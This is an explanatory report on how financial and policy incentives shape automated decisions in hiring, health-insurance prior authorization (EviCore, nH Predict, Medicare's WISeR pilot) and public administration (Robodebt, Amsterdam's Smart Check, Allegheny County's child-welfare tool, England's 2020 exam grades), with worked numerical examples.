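Workday repeated that argument in filings on 10 November 2026, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It opposed the proposed classes, which cover alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. It also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

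The dispute concerns three features of Workday's software, which more than 11,500 organisations use. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday argues that two companies built the features with different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

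There is a serious objection to one case covering all applicants, because two employers could use the same feature with different job descriptions and cut-offs, and only one might end up rejecting more older people. But if applicants had to sue each employer separately, a flaw in the shared model could be hard to find, because each employer would have only a small part of the evidence.

The applicants have had trouble getting that evidence. To belong to the age group, a person must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened her, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. A rejected applicant cannot normally tell which features an employer had switched on. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from them. But some employers, when the applicants asked them for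 it, had said to get it from Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

The magistrate judge also let Workday keep its bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and Workday said the tests were done to get legal advice. Workday could mention the tests in a public fact sheet without having to disclose the results. The ruling gives companies a reason to run such tests through their lawyers. New York City, by contrast, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish a summary of an independent bias audit. Workday did have to hand over reports on the make-up of its workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

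A hearing on the proposed classes is due in March 2027, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

### A right to see the score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring software company Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, they argue that its assessments of applicants are consumer reports, like those from credit bureaus. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must tell applicants before it obtains such a report and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants can also challenge mistakes in the report. Eightfold disputes the claims and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

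The two plaintiffs would not have to prove that Eightfold's ranking discriminates against anyone. If they are right, the vendor is responsible for the accuracy of its reports and the employer for how it uses them. A copy of the report could show that a model had overlooked a degree or misread a job title, but it might not show whether the score predicts good work, a long stay in the job or resemblance to the employer's current staff.

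### The Meta layoffs

Employees can face the same difficulty when a company decides whom to dismiss. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that 26 Meta employees sued in July 2026 over their selection for layoffs. The employees allege that Meta used activity monitoring, counts of how much staff used AI, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings, and that people on medical or parental leave could not build up good scores. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions.

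Both accounts could be partly true if managers chose from a list that software had ranked. A target that counts recent activity would put people on leave near the bottom, even if nobody had told the software to look for them. To show what the tool was set to do, the employees would need to know which measures it used, over what period, and whether anyone had adjusted them for time away. They would also need to know how often managers departed from the ranking, and Meta holds those records.

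## Health coverage: when the reviewer is paid from the savings

Health insurers generally pay only for care they consider "medically necessary", and they check many treatments in advance. In this process, called prior authorization, a doctor describes the patient and the proposed treatment, and the insurer or a company it hires decides whether to cover the treatment. A patient whose request is denied can appeal, pay for the treatment herself, accept a different one or go without.

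Insurers have good reasons to check the treatments doctors recommend. Some of these treatments do little good or cause harm, and a few doctors bill for unnecessary work. According to ProPublica, insurers point to studies in which 20% to 45% of some treatments were wasteful or ineffective. A patient who avoids a useless operation also avoids its risks, and an insurer that pays for fewer such operations can charge lower premiums.

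But doctors often disagree about what is necessary. Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old maintenance worker in Ohio, became short of breath in 2021. His doctor asked twice to examine his arteries with a heart catheter, which generally costs about $3,500, and a review company refused both times. The company later approved a stress test, which costs about $315. Cupp died of a cardiac arrest the day after the test. ProPublica asked four heart specialists to review the case. Three thought the catheter examination was appropriate, and the fourth would have started with the stress test.

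If experts with no stake in the cost can disagree, a reviewer can often find a defensible medical reason to approve or deny a request. An insurer's interest in saving money can then influence the decision in doubtful cases without anyone changing the medical rule, through the cut-off for reviewing a request, a target for staff, or how the reviewer is paid.

### Which requests reach a reviewer

EviCore, the company that refused Cupp's examination, belongs to the insurer Cigna and reviews requests for insurers covering about 100 million people. ProPublica investigated it with another news outlet, the Capitol Forum. EviCore's software estimates each request's chance of approval and can approve it automatically. It sends doubtful requests to nurses and doctors, who compare them with the company's guidelines. Only a doctor can refuse a request.

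Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust how many requests went to these reviewers, using a setting some insiders called "the dial". The company could send them only the requests that scored below 75% if it wanted fewer refusals, or everything below 95% if it wanted more.

Take 1,000 invented requests, and assume that the scores correctly predict what the reviewers would decide.

| Estimated chance of approval | Requests | Refusals if staff review them all |
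|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 14 |
| 85% | 200 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |

With the line at 75%, reviewers see 100 requests and refuse 40. With the line at 95%, they see 300 and refuse 70. The share of all requests refused rises from 4% to 7%, although the guidelines and the reviewers are the same.

The 30 extra refusals may all be correct. With the lower line, the company approves 30 treatments that its own doctors would have rejected, so if its guidelines are sound, the higher line catches more unnecessary care. The higher line also delays 170 patients whose requests the reviewers later approve.

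A company could have an ordinary financial reason for choosing either line. If a review costs $50, it saves money on average when the chance of refusal multiplied by the cost of the treatment is more than $50. A line at 75% then makes sense for a $200 treatment, and a line at 95% for a $1,000 one. This calculation leaves out the harm that delays do to patients, much as the benefits agency's first cut-off left out the harm to honest claimants. If the company counted each delay as a $30 harm, the line for the $1,000 treatment would fall from 95% to 92%.

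Former EviCore employees described two reasons for changing how many requests the company sent to review, neither related to how ill the patients were. They said it sometimes sent more because it was not saving its clients enough to justify their contracts, and that it could do this without the clients' knowledge. They also said insurers could ask it to send fewer when doctors or employers complained about refusals.

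### Contracts that reward lower spending

Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate. Under its more lucrative "risk contracts", EviCore becomes responsible for paying the claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost to $9 million, EviCore keeps the remaining $1 million or shares it with the insurer. EviCore has told insurers they will save $3 for every $1 they spend on its services.

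Under a risk contract, EviCore gains as much when a doctor never requests a scan as when it refuses one. In Vermont, where it worked for the state's Medicaid programme, requests for cardiology scans fell by 38% in just over a year, and requests for radiology scans by 16%. EviCore's parent company attributes such declines to doctors learning about the latest evidence and ordering fewer inappropriate tests. Doctors told ProPublica that the process also discourages legitimate requests. The Vermont figures fit both explanations. The state defended EviCore's recommendations but later stopped requiring prior authorization for advanced scans.

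Refusal rates are also hard to interpret. In Arkansas, where companies must publish them, EviCore has refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021. The comparable rate for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government pays to cover Medicare patients, was about 7% in 2022. But EviCore specialises in expensive and complex procedures, which any reviewer might refuse more often.

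Cigna said in a statement on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. This is compatible with the former employees' account, because software that can only approve requests still affects the number of refusals when it approves fewer. Cigna added that the teams who develop the algorithms and negotiate with clients work separately from the reviewers. That separation may keep reviewers from knowing how much the company would earn from a refusal under a given contract, but it does not prevent colleagues from sending them more cases.

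EviCore says its reviewers apply the same guidelines for every client, and missing information is the most common reason for a refusal, according to the company. In 2018 federal auditors found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients because its cancer guidelines were out of date, and the company retrained its staff.

The reviewers may also have little time. Gail Miller, a doctor who worked for EviCore for nine months, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, often on requests outside her specialty. A doctor can compare a request with a guideline in four minutes, but she can hardly find out whether the patient is an exception to it.

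### When a forecast becomes a staff target

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, used a program called nH Predict for patients who needed rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Its subsidiary naviHealth ran the program, which compares a patient with records of earlier patients and forecasts how long she will need care, for example in a nursing home. The forecast can help a family plan for her return home.

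In a November 2023 investigation for the health news site STAT, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported that managers had turned the forecast into a target. According to internal documents and former employees, the company wanted case managers to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, down from 3% previously. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

Suppose Pearl, an invented 82-year-old with a broken hip, has a forecast of 20 days. One per cent of that is less than five hours. If the target applies to a case manager's average, the manager can let Pearl stay for 24 days, but then her other patients have to leave a total of about four days earlier than forecast. Even a good forecast would not remove this pressure, because if people like Pearl need anywhere from 12 to 30 days, 20 may be the best single prediction and still be wrong for most of them.

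The target also makes the forecast harder to check. Most families cannot afford a longer stay on their own, so if staff end coverage on day 20, Pearl goes home and the forecast appears correct. The model would look very accurate to anyone who later compared predicted and actual stays. To learn whether patients left too soon, they would have to look at falls, hospital readmissions or how well patients could walk.

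The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the large Medicare Advantage insurers in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

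These figures are good evidence that the insurer became stricter, but they do not measure what nH Predict did. They count requests for care that the insurer denied, while the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed after the insurer approved their care. Insurers had also relaxed prior authorization early in the pandemic, which makes 2020 an unusual starting point.

UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide that helps families and care providers understand what a patient may need, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It also said the Senate report mischaracterised its practices. The company may be right that no letter to a patient gave the forecast as the reason. But if managers judged staff by how closely stays matched the forecast, it could still influence when coverage ended.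 Patients' families have sued over this, and the outcome may depend on what the company has to disclose.

### What WISeR pays for a refusal

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, has adopted a payment formula that rewards refusals more directly. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, doctors have rarely had to ask for permission to treat patients. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

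The pilot covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections into the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. One technology company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency chose services with a history of fraud, waste or overuse, some of which can injure patients who do not need them. The pilot does not change Medicare's coverage rules, and it excludes emergency care. Doctors can treat a patient without requesting approval first, but the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

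CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what a company earns when it refuses a request:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

- The regional benchmark is normally the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for visits that included the procedure, adjusted to current local prices.
- The discount is the share of claims for the procedure in that state that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. It stops the company from earning money on savings that Medicare was already making.
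- The quality multiplier is 100% if the company earns at least 85% of the available points for accuracy, speed and other measures. It is 95% for scores from 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

Suppose a nerve stimulator has a benchmark of $6,000 and a discount of 10%. The discount reduces the benchmark to $5,400, and a quarter of that is $1,350. A company with a top quality score earns the full $1,350 for a refusal, and one with the lowest score earns $1,215. Neither company earns anything for an approval.

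The company also earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. In either case, CMS takes back any money it has already paid the company.

CMS wants to avoid wasteful spending, but the formula counts any spending that Medicare avoids on these procedures, so the company can earn money from incorrect refusals as well as correct ones. The formula also does not subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead. If a patient is refused an injection and then has surgery, Medicare may save nothing, yet the company can still collect its share.

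### Whether the safeguards offset the incentive

CMS argues that several safeguards discourage wrongful refusals. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists clinician review, audits, a single payment per patient for each procedure, and the loss of that payment after a successful appeal.

Losing the payment is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because a refusal that someone overturns leaves the company with the same income as an approval. It risks only the extra cost of handling the case. Suppose that cost is $150, including a clinician's time and any resubmissions, and let q be the chance that someone gets the refusal overturned. Refusing a stimulator is then more profitable than approving it if

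(1 − q) × $1,350 > $150,

which is true whenever q is below about 89%. For an injection with a benchmark of $300, the payment would be only $67.50, so the company would lose money by refusing even if nobody challenged it. The incentive to refuse is therefore strongest for expensive procedures.

The single payment prevents a company from earning twice by refusing the same patient twice. CMS adds that companies must review unlimited resubmissions at their own expense, which gives them a reason to get the first decision right. But when a doctor resubmits the stimulator request, approving it costs the company the $1,350 it was due to receive, so it still has a financial reason to stand by its refusal.

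To test the quality multiplier, imagine two companies that each review 1,000 stimulator requests, 200 of which fail Medicare's criteria. One refuses only those 200. The other also refuses 100 requests that meet the criteria, and 40 of those refusals are overturned.

| | Careful company | Aggressive company |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 100 |
| Refusals overturned | 0 | 40 |
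| Refusals that earn a payment | 200 | 260 |
| Quality multiplier | 100% | 90% |
| Total payment | $270,000 | $315,900 |

Handling 100 more refusals would cost the aggressive company $15,000, which leaves it $30,900 ahead even with the lowest possible quality score. It would earn less than the careful company only if at least 66 of the 100 patients won.

CMS has stronger powers than the multiplier. It can withhold payments, demand a plan of corrections or remove a company from the pilot, and a company that hopes for six years of income has good reason to fear removal. That threat works only if audits detect wrongful refusals and CMS acts on them. In June 2026, Democrats in Congress were still pressing the agency for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

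CMS also maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This prevents software from refusing payment by itself. But the clinicians work with a company that earns more when they refuse, and the requirement does little good if they have as little time as Miller had at EviCore.

A company could also earn a payment by refusing a request over paperwork. The participant guide allows refusals for technical errors or insufficient information, and its conditions for payment do not exclude them. CMS may not intend to reward these refusals, since its shorter account ties payment to requests that fail the coverage criteria. Even so, a busy clinic might give up instead of correcting a form, leaving the company with a refusal that nobody had overturned.

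The safeguards make careless refusals less profitable, but a company still has a financial stake in whether it approves or refuses. CMS could reduce that stake by paying a fixed fee for each review and fining companies for wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals. However, a company that earns the same fee whatever it decides has little reason to look hard for waste. Accurate audits would matter under either arrangement.

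### The released records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that EFF published in September. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, refused more than it approved.

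Those numbers are consistent with companies refusing requests to earn more, but they don't prove it. CMS picked procedures it believed doctors overused, and doctors new to the process may have sent incomplete requests. Independent clinicians would have to re-examine a random sample of the refusals to separate these explanations.

At least one company did the opposite of what its payment encouraged. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished. Because CMS would not postpone the start, Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software worked. EFF reports that Innovaccer was still developing or testing some features in April.

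The records contain much clearer evidence of delay. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while waiting for a decision. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients elsewhere in the pilot called it "horrendous".

A second release followed on 27 October, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduce. It includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, gives details:

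| Company | State | What CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | An online portal that missed an extended deadline |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and said the problems were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews. The letters show that CMS noticed problems early and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments, but not how many patients lost care they needed.

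Most of these failures look like the result of a rushed launch. But the payment formula may have made them more harmful, because a company with a backlog loses at most a tenth of its payments for poor quality unless CMS intervenes.

### A fall in use, but of which care?

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from *Changes in Service Use Following the Introduction of AI-Enabled Prior Authorization*, which Neprash and Barnett published in JAMA in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with others during the pilot's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the changes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

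| Procedures | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections into the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other procedures in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Procedures CMS planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

Neprash and Barnett estimated that the pilot reduced injections by about 15% and the other procedures by about 20%, relative to the other states. The procedures in the last row serve as a check. If doctors in the pilot states had become more cautious for an unrelated reason, use of these procedures should have fallen too, but the difference from the other states was not statistically significant. The records covered patients with all kinds of insurance, so the change among Medicare patients could have been larger.

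The pilot therefore probably did reduce the use of these procedures, but the researchers could not determine whether the missing ones would have been wasteful. Suppose doctors in one state would have given 1,000 injections, 700 of which would have helped. A 15% fall leaves 850, whether reviewers stopped only useless injections or doctors abandoned requests at random because of the paperwork. In the first case, none of the 150 missing injections would have helped, and in the second, about 105 would have.

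Some of the missing care may also have been merely delayed. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, which Hanson cites, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. A treatment postponed from March to May lowers the count for the first quarter and raises it for the second. The effect that Neprash and Barnett measured faded between the two quarters, which fits this explanation, but it could also have faded because doctors had learned how to word their requests.

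Researchers could learn more by following patients with the same condition in pilot states and other states, and comparing how many were still in pain, had surgery or went to an emergency department. Reviewing only the refused requests would miss patients whose doctors decided not to submit one.

### Congress and the pilot's future

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the document launching WISeR before it took effect. According to Hanson, the office found that the document in effect transfers authority over some Medicare claims to the companies. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

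The pilot was still running in November under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Congress could use the next spending bill to stop it. Democrats, who have led the opposition to the pilot, take control of both chambers in January.

The pilot now covers care that CMS considers safe to delay, but CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. EFF found that some more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances, were under consideration in a June 2025 planning document. If CMS added urgent care and kept the same formula, a slow answer could do as much harm as a refusal.

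### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

In all these cases the financial incentive was to provide less care, but it can also be to provide more. Practice Fusion supplied doctors with medical-records software that displayed alerts about what a patient might need. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, partly because it had let drug companies pay to influence those alerts.

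One opioid maker paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million to create an alert that prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and choose a treatment, with opioids among the options. The opioid maker's marketing staff helped design the alert, and Practice Fusion had promoted the arrangement as a way to sell more of the drugs. The alert ran from 2016 to 2019.

A doctor who saw the alert had little reason to suspect the drug company's role, since asking about pain is an ordinary part of medicine. Testing whether the alert appeared for the right patients would not have exposed the problem either, because the company had helped decide which patients should trigger it. Practice Fusion admitted the scheme in an agreement with prosecutors. In November 2020 the opioid maker, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to federal charges that included paying Practice Fusion kickbacks.

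## Public administration: budget targets, fraud detection and child protection

A savings target can influence a government department's decisions in much the same way as a fee for turning people down, though departments seldom earn such fees. Someone on benefits cannot switch to another agency the way a rejected borrower can try another lender. Wang and colleagues argue that an organisation owes people more justification when they have little choice about dealing with it, and when it allocates burdens instead of opportunities. Both conditions apply to a demand to repay benefits and to an investigation into how someone treats their children.

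### Robodebt and the savings target

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used automated income checks to demand money from people who had received benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes later investigated it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview.

DHS compared the income people declared with the yearly totals their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If she did not reply, or simply confirmed her employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated her benefit for each fortnight and treated any difference as a debt.

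But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. Suppose Quinn has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each of them. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Quinn owes nothing, but averaging spreads her $26,000 across the whole year as $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would be entitled to only $100, so the software calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,200. A 10% penalty, which DHS also charged, brings her debt to $5,720.

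Before Robodebt, DHS already compared benefit records with tax records. Each year it selected the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, and an officer contacted the person and, if necessary, their employer. Under Robodebt, it planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old pace.

The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Those savings were possible only if people used a website instead of dealing with an official, so DHS deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission found that the officials in charge measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. A false debt such as Quinn's would count as a success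 by those measures.

DHS had evidence of the problem before the full launch. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could expect to calculate most debts by averaging. By late January 2017, it had used averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some recipients had been overpaid, and a government has good reason to recover that money. But DHS treated a mismatch as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it. This sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the DHS website had told people to keep them for six months.

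### What the Cabinet approved

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned DHS about averaging. Its lawyers advised in late 2014 that the method might not be lawful. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a document saying that the plan would need new legislation, and agreed that officials should develop the plan further. By early March, the proposal for the Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

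Ministers had the authority to look for savings but not to override the Social Security Act. The committee approved a savings forecast without an accurate account of the method behind it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it followed the law. The anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by both, but not enough admissible evidence to seek prosecutions. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

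Holmes's preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), criticises how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Their willingness to oblige explains more about Robodebt than the software does, because the calculation was simple enough to do by hand and officials knew what was wrong with it.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser rejected the method. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That exceeds what the whole package was supposed to save, though part of it was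 money the government should never have collected. People also went without food, and the royal commission knew of several who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. Three years later, a private member's bill proposed requirements for transparency, human oversight and review (Wright (2026), in *No more Robodebt*).

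### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam took far more care over Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. In a recent national scandal, recounted by Wang and colleagues, the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and the whole cabinet had resigned. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, describes what the city did to avoid repeating it.

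Dutch cities administer welfare, so Amsterdam already had the authority to check applications. Caseworkers referred suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to flag fewer people and find a higher proportion of applications with errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

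The developers used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefit claims. They left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The city also hired outside reviewers and consulted its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients. Members of the council objected to the project, but the city went ahead.

For its fairness test, the city wanted wrongful investigations to be spread evenly between groups. The first model failed because it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality too often. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others when the model learned. This largely removed the disparity in tests on past cases.

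In 2023 the city tested the model on real applications for three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. One possible reason is that the model was trained on data about people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, but had to assess every applicant. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on it and €35,000 on consultants.

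The city deserves credit for defining failure in advance and stopping when the pilot failed. But even if Smart Check had passed every test, the Participation Council would still have objected to using software to judge poor people as potential suspects at all.

### Predicting which children will be removed

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a score from 1 to 20 for the household. State law requires them to investigate the most serious allegations, so the score matters mainly for the others, where they can decide whether to investigate. The county's Department of Human Services commissioned the tool from academic researchers and introduced it in 2016.

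The department wants to identify children in danger but often cannot observe harm directly, so the tool predicts whether a court will place a child in foster care within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the developers later dropped that outcome.

Removal from home is an imperfect proxy for harm, because it depends on an official finding the harm and deciding that removal is the right response. Poverty can also raise the score. The county has far more data on families who use public services than on those who pay for private treatment. Wang and colleagues point out that a high score can reflect either abuse or a lack of money, and the model cannot distinguish the two. A lack of money may call for material help instead of an investigation.

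The developers reasonably reply that the staff who see the score do not decide on removals, so they cannot make a prediction come true on their own. The developers also compared the scores with hospital records and found that high-scoring children had far more visits for injuries. This suggests that the tool detects real danger as well as official attention. The problem remains, because an investigation is usually a step towards removal, and two equally endangered children can still get different scores.

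Some of the tool's effects depend on decisions that look minor. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues examined the county's data and design documents. The tool scores each child separately, then gives the household the highest of those scores. If each child had an independent 10% chance of a high score, a household with one child would have a 10% chance of being labelled high-risk. With four children, the chance would be

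1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real effect is smaller, but the rule still counts against large families. Its purpose is reasonable, since one child in danger is enough to justify a visit. The county could have used the average score instead, at the risk of overlooking a child in danger.

Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the use of records from jails and mental health services. A parent cannot erase a past stay in jail, so it may keep raising the family's score long after her life has changed. They calculated that one version of the county's rules would have labelled about 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households.

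County officials reply that the tool only advises staff, who can consult the same records without it, and that the calculations describe a hypothetical system without human judgment. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found some support for the officials' position. If staff had followed the scores alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children, compared with an actual gap of 9 points. This supports the county's decision to keep people in charge, but not the tool itself, since staff narrowed the gap partly by disagreeing with it.

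The tool's reported accuracy also calls for caution. Its creators compared the tool to a mammogram and reported 77% accuracy in predicting placement. They later found that their early estimates were too high because information from the test cases had leaked into the training data.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades without them. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed it to keep the national distribution of grades similar to that of previous years, so Ofqual had clear political authority for its objective.

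There was a good reason for the instruction. Teachers had submitted the grades they expected each pupil to get, which would have raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from about 25% to 38%. Universities could not have compared the 2020 results with those of other years, and pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out to pupils with optimistic ones.

Teachers also ranked their pupils in each subject. Ofqual predicted how many pupils at each school should get each grade, then handed out the grades in rank order. In simplified form, the predicted share of pupils getting a grade was

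C + r × (q − p),

where C is the share who got that grade at the school in recent years. The model used earlier exam results to predict this share for the current pupils (q) and for the past ones (p). The remaining term, r, is the proportion of current pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had.

Suppose Rosa is the best of 20 maths pupils at a school where nobody has recently got an A*, so C = 0. Her classmates are slightly stronger than past pupils, with q = 4% and p = 2%, and Ofqual has earlier results for 90% of them. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%, or about a third of one pupil, so Rosa would probably get an A at best, however good she is. A pupil of the same ability at a school with many past A* grades could easily get an A*.

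Ofqual relied wholly or partly on teachers' grades for small classes, rather than applying its full method, because a few past results are a poor basis for prediction. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted. Pupils protested, and four days after the results came out, the government let them keep the teacher's grade if it was higher. Grades then rose sharply, as Ofqual had feared.

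The model kept the national results fairly stable, so it met the objective Williamson had set. But a method can get the national totals right and many individual grades wrong. If two pupils deserve an A and a C, and the model gives each the other's grade, the distribution is still correct. Ofqual tried to be accurate about individuals too, but it had very little evidence about them beyond a teacher's ranking.

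### Policy choices that look technical

Wang and colleagues argue that predicting individual outcomes appeals to officials partly because it seems to take the politics out of a decision. Once officials have chosen an outcome, the best policy appears to be whatever predicts it most accurately. Critics can then dispute the model's accuracy, but they may overlook the choices of which outcome to predict and how to act on the prediction.

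A county that predicts a child will enter foster care must still decide whether to investigate the family, pay its heating bill or leave it alone, and each response could change what happens next. Supporters of prediction sometimes compare these problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because an umbrella's use is obvious and carrying one does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues looked for social problems that meet both conditions and found none.

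One proposal would redirect hip and knee replacements away from patients likely to die soon after surgery. Replacing the 10% of recipients with the highest predicted risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, or nearly four people for each futile operation avoided. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much pain the wait causes and who gets the operations instead.

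The seven flaws they attribute to predictive optimization are:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision
- the target may differ from what people care about
- the training data may not resemble the people the system is used on
- many events in people's lives are hard to predict
- errors may fall more heavily on some groups
- proper appeals cost money, which reduces the promised efficiency
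- people may change their behaviour to get a better score.

An official could raise most of these objections against any decision method. Wang and colleagues single out prediction because these flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise. They argue that a system that cannot deliver these benefits lacks even the minimum needed for legitimacy. Their evidence is fairly concrete for the Allegheny tool, but partial or circumstantial on all seven points for a life insurance model. They attribute such gaps in the evidence largely to secrecy.

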